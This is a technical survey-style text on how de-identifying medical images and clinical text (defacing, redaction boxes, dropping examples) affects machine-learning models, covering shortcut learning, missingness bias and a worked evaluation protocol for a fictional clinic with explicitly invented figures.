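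Comparing defacing with rescanning can also understate the effect of defacing, because differences between repeat scans are mostly random and tend to cancel out over many patients, while a defacing tool can shift every scan in the same direction. MRI_Deface mostly changed the results at the base of the frontal lobes and the tips of the temporal lobes. These areas shrink in frontotemporal dementia, so a model trained on such scans could learn an inaccurate pattern for that disease, no matter how many patients the training data included.

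### An age-prediction contest

In 2024, a Brazilian radiology society, the Sociedade Paulista de Radiologia, ran a contest to predict patients' ages from head CT scans. The organizers hid the faces by filling the space around each head with random values typical of skin and fat. Contestants trained on 2,377 altered scans, and the organizers tested the models on 148 others.

The organizers later ran the first- and third-place models on the original versions of the test scans. The winner's average error rose from 2.8 to 3.2 years, and the other model's rose from 3.4 to 3.8. Only the winner's change was statistically significant, but the p-values were close (0.038 and 0.051) and both errors rose by 0.4 years, so the switch probably affected both models similarly.

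The models lost little accuracy when switched to unaltered scans, as with the milder tools on neck scans. Nobody trained the same models on original faces, so the contest did not measure how much hiding the faces reduced accuracy. Skin and facial bones change with age, so models trained on the original scans might have made better predictions.

### Rebuilding the face

In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse defacing with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on scans of 180 people to produce a complete head from a defaced one. One model generated a coarse version, and another added detail a few slices at a time.

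The models were tested on 484 other people, 469 of them from a different dataset. Measured by the distance between skin surfaces, the rebuilt faces were closer to the real ones than an average face was. This held for scans defaced with PyDeface, FSL_deface, QuickShear and MRI_Deface, but not for scans with everything except the brain removed, so the tissue left around the cut probably guided the models. A smaller distance makes a match to a photograph more likely, but measuring distance does not test recognition.

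mri_reface held up better. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three attacks on 469 refaced scans, including one that tried to find and cut out the artificial face before rebuilding the real one. The best results looked realistic but were no closer to the real faces than an average face was. One of the co-authors led the development of mri_reface. An attacker may not need to rebuild anything, though, since face-recognition software matched 30% of refaced scans in the earlier experiment.

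An attacker can also identify someone from the brain itself. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a study that re-identified 66–73% of people from brain features after defacing. This attack requires another brain scan of the same person, which few attackers have.

The 2025 study also showed that facial tissue carries medical information. Gao, Xu and colleagues used the facial part of head MRI scans to predict the density of muscles elsewhere in the body, measured with CT. Predictions from defaced scans were significantly worse, and for the shin muscles, only predictions from the original scans were better than chance. A model trained on defaced heads would miss these relationships, and a test limited to the brain would not reveal the loss.

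### Leaving out tissue, scans or patients

Some curators keep only the brain in each scan, which is called skull stripping. Gao, Landman and colleagues note that skull stripping makes defacing unnecessary if done well, and it resisted the rebuilding attack. Wang, Dai and colleagues consider it reasonable for models that are trained and used only on stripped scans. Stripped scans lack the skull, eyes, sinuses and scalp, so they can't be used to train models for diseases in those areas. A model trained on stripped scans also faces a distribution shift when a hospital uses it on scans of the whole head.

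Dropping the scans on which defacing failed can skew the data. In the check of 200 scans, 179 came from a study of people aged 42 to 95, some with dementia, and 21 came from healthy volunteers. QuickShear failed on 56% of the first group and 5% of the second, so dropping its failures would reduce the first group's share from 90% to 80%. The groups were also scanned on different scanners, so differences between the people may not explain the whole gap. The pattern is still worrying, because a curator who wants to study dementia would lose mostly the relevant patients. For the neck scans, requiring all three tools to work removed 26 of the 55 patients.

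The patients who are hardest to de-identify may be the most valuable for training. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026), experts rated the re-identification risk of raw scans at 4. They lowered their rating for defaced scans from 3 to 2, but only for people without visible abnormalities. An unusual skull can identify someone even after defacing, and blurring would not hide it. Dropping such patients protects them but removes rare deformities and surgical results that a model has few other chances to learn from.

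A brain or neck model couldn't be trained if every head scan were dropped, so archives have looked for ways to share these scans. The Human Connectome Project and OpenNeuro, two large sources of public brain scans, require defacing, according to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025). The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) instead restricts access. Its *Data Usage Policy* has required an account and a signed agreement since January 2022 to download head scans that could reveal a face. Gao, Xu and colleagues recommend either restricting access in this way or sharing brain images with the face and skull removed, together with measurements of the face and skull taken beforehand. Restricted access keeps the tissue a model needs, but it relies on every recipient to follow the rules.

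## When the redaction mark becomes a cue for the label

Redaction can add information to an example as well as remove it. A black box on a chest film hides the patient's name but also shows that the film had one. If names appear more often on the films of sick patients, the box predicts disease. A model that learns to rely on the box then makes mistakes on films without one.

### How a mark comes to predict disease

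Records from some hospitals and machines, and some types of note, contain more identifiers than others, and they also come from sicker or healthier patients. Redaction leaves a mark exactly where each identifier was, so the marks still distinguish these sources. Training favors any feature that lowers the model's error, so the model can learn to predict the label from the marks.

The first two conditions occur in real hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films had inverted colours and distinctive text showing the side of the body and the type of machine. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among patients with portable films on the wards and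 32.8% in the emergency department. A neural network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test films. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they later looked at the films. If a curator had covered the text on the emergency films, the boxes would have marked the group with less pneumonia.

Redaction marks in text can also become cues for the label. In the public MIMIC-CXR reports, "compared with ___" hides the date of an earlier X-ray but still shows that the patient had one. Patients who need repeated X-rays are probably sicker on average, so a model could learn to associate the underscores with disease.

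A link of this kind is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on one is using a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Photographs of waterbirds usually show water because the birds live near it. If only the waterbird photographs in a dataset have a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird exists only in that dataset. Similarly, portable machines are used on sicker patients in the world, but the link between black boxes and disease exists only in the curator's data.

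The survey also explains why models use shortcuts when better evidence is available. Training does not specify how a model should solve its task, and models tend to learn the feature that is simpler or less noisy. A black rectangle looks much the same on every film, while the signs of early lung disease are faint and vary from patient to patient.

### The 1,000 films after redaction

In the hypothetical set of chest X-rays, the curator now keeps all 1,000 films and covers each name with a black box. The boxes appear on 450 portable films, 180 of them from diseased patients, and on 50 fixed films, 5 of them from diseased patients.

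| Films | Number | Diseased patients | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a black box | 500 | 185 | 37% |
| Without a box | 500 | 65 | 13% |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

Within each machine type, the box carries no information about the label, so a model that recognized the machine perfectly from the rest of the image would gain nothing from the box. But a model that finds the box easier to recognize than the machine can use the box as a substitute.

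Suppose a clinic with the same mix of patients uses the model on films without boxes. If the model relied on the box alone, it would give every patient a 13% chance of disease. The true rate is 25% overall and 40% for patients imaged on portable machines.

A model that combines the box with the lung findings makes a smaller mistake of the same kind. For a film without a box whose findings imply a 50% chance of disease among all the hospital's patients, the model estimates 31%. The model trained after dropping gives the same estimate, because the films without a box are the ones that dropping would have kept. If the film comes from a portable machine, the true chance is 67%, since the findings triple the starting odds of 40:60 for portable films.

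Redaction still has an advantage over dropping. The model trains on portable films from 200 diseased patients instead of 20, so it should be better at recognizing the disease, even though it underestimates the probability of disease on films without boxes.

The hospital would not discover the problem by testing the model on other films from the redacted collection. Boxes appear on 74% of the diseased patients' films and 42% of the others, so ranking patients by the box alone gives an AUC (the probability that a random diseased patient ranks above a random healthy one) of 0.66. At the clinic without boxes, the same ranking would score 0.5, which is chance. Testing each film with and without its box exposes the fault more directly.

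### Evidence from marks left by removal

Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on photographs with every person covered in grey, and the models then failed to find uncovered people. This is direct evidence that a model can come to depend on a redaction mark. In their photographs, the mark matched the label perfectly because every grey shape was a person. A black box on a hospital film is only partly linked to the disease, so depending on it would help a model less.

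Brain scans provide a less extreme case. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to distinguish 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex. Accuracy was 71% on whole-head scans and 82% after software had removed everything except the brain. It stayed between 78% and 82% when the researchers turned the stripped scans into pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. Maps of the most influential image regions showed that the networks relied mainly on the outline of the brain, which skull stripping had turned into a sharp edge.

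Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut, but the outline also contains real medical information, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. One result suggests that stripping was not essential. Without it, accuracy was 78% on whole-head scans converted to black and white at the highest of three brightness thresholds. The experiment shows that removing tissue can change which features a model uses, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned something false.

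### Evidence from similar marks

In some other studies, researchers add marks that resemble redaction. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, 2023), black dots appear on 78% of the pneumonia films and 10% of the healthy ones. About 86% of the films with a dot therefore show pneumonia, compared with 16% of those without one. This link is much stronger than in the example with 1,000 films.

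*DeCoDEx* (2024) describes a similar dataset, in which most films showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) have a black dot in the centre. To find out what a classifier relied on, the researchers used an image generator to edit films so that the classifier would change its answer. A standard version of this method mostly edited the dot instead of the signs of disease, which suggests that the classifier had learned to use the dot.

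Hospitals also leave unintentional marks on X-ray films. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on films from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% were labelled as showing it, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The table shows the results of a network trained on films from both.

| Test films | AUC |
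|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| A third hospital group, in Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixed test than on either hospital's films alone, probably because it could use the difference between the hospitals there. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the films from these two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal token that staff place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. But it did not need the token, since on average 73% of the regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

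DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether a network used such markers. They built their dataset in a common way, taking all the COVID-19-positive films from one collection, assembled from publications and websites, and all the negative films from the NIH. The network lost half of its predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain.

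The researchers then swapped the left and right markers between positive and negative films. A marker in the style of the positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative films lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The network had therefore learned to treat the marker style as a sign of the disease. A black box in the corner is at least as easy to see, so a network could plausibly learn to use it in the same way.

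### What remains after covering the organ

Covering the relevant part of an image shows how much a model can learn from the rest. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five versions of a Spanish chest X-ray dataset: one intact, two showing only the lungs, and two showing everything except the lungs. They cut out the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle, because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the lung's shape.

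When the training and test films had the same kind of masking, the AUC for pleural effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with a rectangle over the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72. A radiology resident who looked at films without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions that were present. On intact films from the NIH, the networks trained with the rectangle had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions, because they had learned signs that worked almost only in the collection they were trained on.

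The researchers did not identify all these signs. Some may be medical, since fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the masked area, and the heart stays visible when only the lungs are masked. The poor results on NIH films suggest that most are not medical.

The study also shows that the size of a mask can be a cue. Sourget and colleagues trained a network to detect glaucoma from photographs that showed only the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for the images of one class only, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The larger area also showed a little more of the eye, but the perfect score suggests that the network was using size. Boxes over names also vary in size, because machines print text in different fonts and layouts. Even if two hospitals both cover every name, a network could therefore tell the hospitals apart by their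 boxes.

### When a model trained on intact inputs misreads masked ones

The opposite problem occurs when a model learns from intact examples and then has to process redacted ones. A hospital might train a model on its own unaltered films, then black out the names on new films before sending them to an outside service that runs the model. The model has never seen a black box and may treat it as part of the image.

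This fault is called missingness bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches in ImageNet images and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With half of each image blacked out, the network predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. Its answers soon changed even when the patches covered the least relevant parts of the image. Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong answers were largely unrelated to the original subject.

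A vision transformer avoided most of the problem. It divides a picture into tiles and processes them as a set, so the researchers could leave out the covered tiles instead of painting them black. A hospital that uses such a model could likewise leave out any tiles that contain a name. ResNet-50 also became much more stable after retraining on photographs with half the patches randomly blacked out.

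In medicine, the bias can push predictions in a dangerous direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, used a network that detects brain tumours on MRI scans. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the network tended to answer "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked inputs:

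$$\sum_c p'_c \log\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share of masked inputs. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy and 80% of the masked ones, the result is 0.19, and it would be 0 if the shares had not changed. The measure misses errors that cancel out. A model that wrongly changed ten scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumour" would also score 0.

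Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias with a small linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that its answer on a masked input matches its answer on the intact one. This often matched or beat retraining, and it left the model unchanged. Methods that let a model skip missing values were less reliable, and they made the bias worse on two of three tabular datasets. Fitting the correction requires a sample of inputs in both masked and intact versions, which a hospital that redacts its own films already has. The correction cannot restore medically useful information that the box covered.

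These experiments masked much more of each image than redacting a name usually does. In Larson and Leach's test, small boxes on 445 résumés changed none of a classifier's predictions. Missingness bias is therefore a greater danger when redaction covers a large area, as in a defaced head scan or a page with every line of text covered.

### Giving every example the same mark

If every film has the same box in the same corner, the box doesn't help predict the label. The curator doesn't need a detector for names in that corner, and the user can add the same box to new films so that they match the training films. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) describes a similar approach for a public set of chest X-rays, in which a simple algorithm removed all text from the films and people checked the results by hand. The gaps therefore do not show which text was a name, though they may still show how much text each machine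 prints.

This method fails when the marks are not uniform. If one hospital prints names at the top left and another at the bottom right, covering each name in place leaves boxes that identify the hospital, so the curator has to cover both corners on every film. The boxes then hide more of the image, including the letter that marks left or right. If the user does not add the same boxes to new films, those films will have uncovered corners, which the training films did not.

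It is also hard to apply to text, because a curator can't insert a natural-looking date into a note that never had one. The number of placeholders will therefore still vary with the type of note.

### Adding marks at random

The curator can instead put decoy boxes on some films that have no name. Choosing these films at random doesn't work well in the film example. The 500 films without a name have a disease rate of 13%, so adding boxes to a random half of them leaves 250 films without a box, still at about 13%.

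The decoys must make boxes equally common on films from both kinds of machine. Since 90% of the portable films have boxes, the curator has to add decoys to 400 of the 450 fixed films that have none.

| What the curator does | Films with a box | Prevalence with a box | Prevalence without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers each name | 500 | 37% | 13% |
| Also covers half of the other films at random | 750 | 29% | 13% |
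| Also covers 400 fixed films without a name | 900 | 25% | 25% |
| Covers the same corner of every film | 1,000 | 25% | No such films |

With 900 boxes, 100 of the training films still have an uncovered corner, which prepares the model for unredacted films. The curator must know which machine took each film. The decoys must also have the same sizes and positions as the real boxes, or the model can learn to tell them apart.

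### Surrogates and repainting

Replacing a printed name with an invented one leaves no box, but it preserves the link between printed names and disease, because films with a name still have a disease rate of 37%. This may do no harm at the hospital, since its portable machines will go on printing names. But the model would underestimate the risk at a clinic whose machines print no names, just as it does when boxes are missing.

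Painting plausible background over the name also leaves no box, but the repainted area may have a slightly different texture. A network could learn that texture as a cue even if people cannot see the difference.

Generative models also do not reliably remove the cues they are meant to remove. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) used skin photographs in which a ruler often appeared next to melanomas. A generative model repainted everything except the skin lesion in the style of the images on which the classifier would be used. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on those images.

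| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.146 |
| Everything except the lesion masked | 0.385 |
| Original images plus repainted ones | 0.344 |
| Larger set chosen to avoid the ruler cue | 0.742 |

The accuracy of 0.146 is so low that the classifier was probably relying on the rulers. Repainting helped, but not more than masking, and both were far from the best result. The generator removed the ruler from only 47% of the malignant images and added one to 39% of the benign ones. On chest X-rays, repainting raised the AUC at another hospital only from 0.490 to 0.546, barely above chance. These experiments changed most of each image. Filling a small corner is easier, so it may work better.

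### Balancing the sources

The curator can also leave the marks in place and weight the examples so that disease is equally common in every source. In the film example, each diseased patient on a fixed machine would count 2.5 times and each on a portable machine 0.625 times, with smaller adjustments for the healthy patients. The disease rate would then be 25% for both machine types, and for films with and without a box.

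Balancing by the box alone is simpler, because the curator always knows which films have one, but it creates a new false link. The overall disease rate would be 25% for films with and without a box. Among portable films, however, it would be 27% with a box and 60% without. A model that could recognize the machine would learn that a portable film without a box is a sign of disease.

Zech and colleagues tested the effect of balancing pneumonia rates between two hospitals, using 20,000 patients, half from each, and keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. Balancing lowered the AUC on the original hospitals' films and probably raised it elsewhere, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because those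 films included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured how much information about a shortcut remains in a network after balancing. They trained networks on chest films in which the patient's sex matched the presence of pleural effusion 95% of the time, then tested them on films with the link reversed. Repeating the rare combinations during training raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84. But the patient's sex could still be predicted with 67% accuracy from the part of the network's internal representation meant for effusion, compared with 85% before balancing and 50% for guessing. Adding a training penalty to separate information about sex from information about effusion reduced this to 54%, with an AUC of 0.85.

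The harm also depended on how strong the link was. On an easy task with handwritten digits, the remedies made little difference until the link was stronger than 85%. A box that raises the disease rate from 13% to 37% might therefore do little damage if the disease is easy to see, but more if it is subtle.

At the original hospital, patients on portable machines really are sicker, but a balanced model gives them the same starting risk as everyone else. It therefore underestimates their risk unless someone corrects its output for the machine type. Balancing also depends on the curator's records. If nobody had recorded the department at Mount Sinai, a curator could not have balanced the wards against the emergency department. Weighting cannot balance a source that contains only one label, as in the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt. If everyone in a collection has the disease,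 the curator has to find films of healthy patients from the same hospitals.

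## Testing a model when both versions of the data are at hand

A developer who still has the original data can measure how redacting or dropping examples changes a model by training on each version and comparing the results. The six steps below all use the example of a fictional clinic with made-up figures.

The clinic wants a model that sorts patients' messages into ten categories, such as appointment requests, billing questions and possible side effects of a drug. It has 20,000 labelled messages for training and 5,000 for testing. In each set, 15% of the messages contain a name, date or other identifier. Only 4% of messages are about possible side effects, but 80% of those contain an identifier, usually the date the patient started the drug.

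### Step 1: train on each version, with controls

The developer needs at least four training sets:

- Original: all 20,000 messages, unaltered.
- Redacted: all 20,000, with typed placeholders.
- Dropped: the 17,000 messages without identifiers.
- Random drop: the original set minus 3,000 messages chosen at random.

Dropping the sensitive examples makes the training set smaller and changes its content, while dropping the same number at random only makes it smaller. Comparing the two separates the effect of losing examples from the effect of losing these particular ones. In *MM-DataLoop* (2026), removing 9,967 science questions that an automatic checker had flagged raised a model's average score by 0.49 points, to 62.95. Removing the same number at random gave 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42 in three tries, so the filter did little better than chance. A developer who had tried only the third random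 removal would have credited the filter with a half-point gain. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compares several selection methods with five random draws each time, and most of the methods score within the range of the random draws. The clinic should make a new random draw for each training run.

A random drop cannot show whether the harm comes from which messages the filter removed or from the changed mix of categories. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separate these effects with extra training sets in *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition*. The clinic can use one of them, a matched drop, which randomly removes the same number of messages from each category as the real filter did. Here it removes 640 of the 800 side-effect messages. The gap between the random drop and the matched drop measures the effect of the changed mix, and the gap between the matched drop and the real one measures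 the effect of which messages the filter removed. If the filter removes every example of a group, the developer should report the effect of that loss separately.

All the models should also get the same number of training updates. If each model passes through its data the same number of times, a smaller dataset gives fewer updates. Yu, Liu and Cai (2026), in *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?*, trained models to estimate the speed of seismic waves. They gave every model in their main comparison of dataset sizes 585 updates, so each recording appeared four or five times in the set of 29,788 and 15 times in a subset of 9,929. Filtering out noisy recordings increased the error in short training runs, but in longer ones it did better than a random subset of the same size.

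Finally, the developer should train each model several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The clinic uses five seeds.

### Step 2: test every model on both kinds of input

Every model sorts the same 5,000 test messages twice, once unredacted and once redacted. The invented results below are the percentages of messages sorted correctly, averaged over the five seeds.

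| Training set | Tested on original messages | Tested on redacted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Redacted | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Dropped | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Random drop | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Matched drop | 89.4 | 88.7 |

The top left cell is the baseline. The cell to its right measures how a model trained on originals performs when a user redacts messages before giving them to it. The loss from the baseline comes partly from missing information and partly from unfamiliar placeholders. Sahlsten and colleagues found that models trained on originals scored worse on neck scans after defacing, and that result belongs in the same cell.

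For the redacted model, the left cell shows how well it performs on ordinary messages, and the right cell how well it performs on new messages redacted in the same way. If both cells fall below the baseline, redaction has probably removed useful information. If only the left one does, the model has probably adapted to placeholders that ordinary messages lack. Placeholders that predict the category can raise the score in the right cell, so a high score there is not necessarily a good sign.

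The left cell for the dropped model shows how well it handles the kind of messages the filter removed. The right cell shows whether it can handle placeholders, which it has never seen. The two control rows give comparison scores for each column. Which column matters most depends on the real deployment, and testing only on filtered data can mislead. Yu and colleagues got almost identical errors on all the test recordings from training on filtered and full data (0.0406 and 0.0405 km/s), but training on filtered data appeared 9.9% better when they tested only on clear recordings.

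Larson and Leach show how to tell whether a model does worse on redacted data because the test is harder or because the model relied on what was removed. When they erased the lawsuit codes from scanned pages at test time, image models that had trained on pages with codes lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Models that trained and tested without codes scored only 0.5 to 1.0 points below those that trained and tested with them. Four general-purpose models that had never trained on this collection became slightly more accurate without the codes. Erasing the codes therefore had not made the pages harder in general, and the large losses came from models that had learned to rely on the codes.

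### Step 3: break the results into slices

The largest gap from the baseline in the left column of the clinic's grid is only 0.6 points, but one of the ten categories shows a problem. The developer should therefore also compare the models on each slice, a subset of test examples that share a property such as patient group, site, class or number of removed spans. The table gives results, also invented, on original messages.

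| Training set | Side effects (200 messages) | Other categories (4,800 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 90.4 |
| Redacted | 71.0 | 90.3 |
| Dropped | 62.0 | 90.5 |
| Random drop | 79.0 | 90.2 |
| Matched drop | 66.0 | 90.4 |

The model trained without the sensitive examples misses 38% of the side-effect messages, nearly twice as many as the original model. The overall average barely changes because those messages are 4% of the test. Each row should be compared with the original model on the same slice, not with the overall average, because the original model already did worse on side effects than on other messages, before any redaction.

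Larson and Leach found a similar concentration. On 3,553 test pages that reviewers could not assign to a single category, removing the codes lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points. On the other 36,446 pages, it lowered them by 2.2 to 3.6 points.

The developer should list the slices before seeing the results, because a search through enough slices will find a bad one by luck. Software can also look for unexpected failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent subset $S$ on which the model's expected loss exceeds its loss on the whole population by more than a margin $\epsilon$:

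$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon$$

The search needs examples outside the training set, since a large model may fit its training data almost perfectly. The slices it finds still need to be checked. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that no ground truth exists for error slices, and that fixing one can improve others that overlap with it. A slice can also be too broad. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), a group of blond men contains separate failures for young men and for men with rosy cheeks.

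Small slices need enough test examples. Suppose that exactly one of two models is right on a share $q$ of the examples, and that their accuracies differ by $d$. The number of examples needed to detect the difference nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx 10.5\,\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}.$$

If $q$ is 20%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 200 examples, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 830. The clinic's side-effect slice can therefore be used to detect a large loss but not a moderate one. Only 40 of its messages contain no identifier. The original model sorts 80% of these correctly and the redacted model 68%, but the difference is about five messages, too few to support a conclusion.

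Examples from one patient resemble one another, so ten messages from one person give less evidence than ten from different people. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) handles this by using the whole note, not each identifier in it, as the unit in its significance tests. A developer with too few examples in a slice can collect more, combine similar slices, or report that the result was inconclusive.

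### Step 4: train a classifier on the marks alone

The redaction marks may themselves predict the label. To find out, the developer trains a small classifier on the marks alone, using the number, types and order of the placeholders for text, or the position and size of each box for images. If the classifier beats chance on new examples, the marks carry information about the label.

Larson and Leach trained a classifier of this kind on the positions, sizes and formats of the lawsuit codes. Even the filenames, which contain the codes, gave 68.8% accuracy over 16 categories, where guessing gives about 6%. Filenames and metadata can therefore also reveal the label, and the developer should check them if the model or its training code can read them.

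In the clinic's data, a placeholder appears in 80% of the side-effect messages and 12% of the others. Ranking messages by whether they contain a placeholder identifies the side-effect messages with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for chance.

This still doesn't prove that the full model uses the marks. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test that second claim in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Their system works in stages:

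1. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The system checks whether the classifier gives that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different label.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the system measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

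BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. One pattern, a combination of words such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, raised the odds of a contradiction label tenfold, but neither classifier relied on it. On film reviews, the system found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test, as expected, because words like "wonderful" are real evidence about a review. The method misses patterns that a short program can't express, and a rewrite may change more than the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

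A developer who has redacted the data already knows which pattern to test. The clinic adds the word DATE to the end of 500 test messages that contain no identifiers and belong to categories other than side effects. The redacted model then reclassifies 30 of them as side effects, while the original model reclassifies 3, so DATE has become a cue for side effects in the redacted model.

The equivalent test for films is to add a box where there was no name. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes such a test on 452 films. The researchers covered either the finding or a region of the same size elsewhere, often the mirror-image region on the other side of the chest, and counted how many answers changed. If boxes differ in shape, the developer can also check whether shape matters. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*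 (2022), the researchers cut each mask into four pieces and rearranged them, which destroyed its outline but kept the covered area the same.

### Step 5: add tasks that need the removed content

*CIPHER* (2026) uses the same questions to test models on redacted records and on versions with the gaps filled, in some cases with surrogates. It compares scores only on questions whose answers are available in both versions, which shows how much the gaps disturb a model that still has the facts it needs. The developer also needs questions that can be answered only from the removed content, such as names or dates, because a standard test may not cover it.

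Because timing matters to the clinic, it labels each side-effect message in the training data by whether the symptom began within two weeks of the first dose, and trains the models to predict this too. It then writes 400 test messages with invented names and dates, half of them inside the two weeks. The original model is right on 86% of these messages, the random-drop model on 85%, the dropped model on 61% and the redacted model on 58%, while guessing would give 50%. The category test did not show this loss of accuracy in the dropped and redacted models.

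For a model that writes text, the developer should also count leftover placeholders in its answers, as Furukawa and Oprea did. Tests in different formats can give different results. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed examples likely to cause misbehaviour from a chat dataset. The retrained models usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

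### Step 6: compare the differences with the variation between seeds

Two models that differ only in their random seed can score very differently. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range larger than any effect the authors had measured from changes to the data or the training method. The repeated runs overturned five conclusions they had already written down. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, but the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%.

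*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a simple threshold for comparing two averages. If each model has $S$ seeds and the scores have a standard deviation $s$ between seeds, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{S}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With five seeds, the threshold is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with three it is about 2.3. At the clinic, the overall accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, so differences below 0.7 could be luck. For the side-effect slice, the standard deviation is 3 points and the threshold 4.4.

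Before training, the developer can estimate how many seeds a given effect will need. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{3.24\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per model to detect a difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, an effect of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds and one of 3.2 points about 40. Their estimate of the standard deviation is itself very uncertain, since three runs are compatible with anything from 2.3 to 27.7.

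Random variation in results comes from more than the seed. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated training 200 times for each of several sources of variation. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. They recommend randomizing as many sources as possible, including the choice of training settings. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) adds that changing only the seed samples a small and biased part of the models a method can produce. The clinic should therefore also vary how it divides its messages into training and test sets, while giving every model the same division within each repetition.

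With ten categories and four altered training sets, the developer makes 40 comparisons with the original model, and about two would probably pass a 5% test by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which MedDeID applies across 27 groups of results, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It requires stronger evidence when few of the comparisons look significant.

### The clinic's verdict

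No training set lowers the overall score on original messages by more than 0.6 points, within the 0.7-point threshold. On this evidence alone, the clinic could safely use either the redacted data or the data with sensitive examples dropped.

Dropping lowers the score on side effects by 18 points, four times the threshold. The random drop lowers it by only 1 point, so the smaller dataset is not the cause. The matched drop lowers it by 14, and the remaining 4 points are within the threshold. Most of the decline therefore comes from having 160 side-effect messages to learn from instead of 800.

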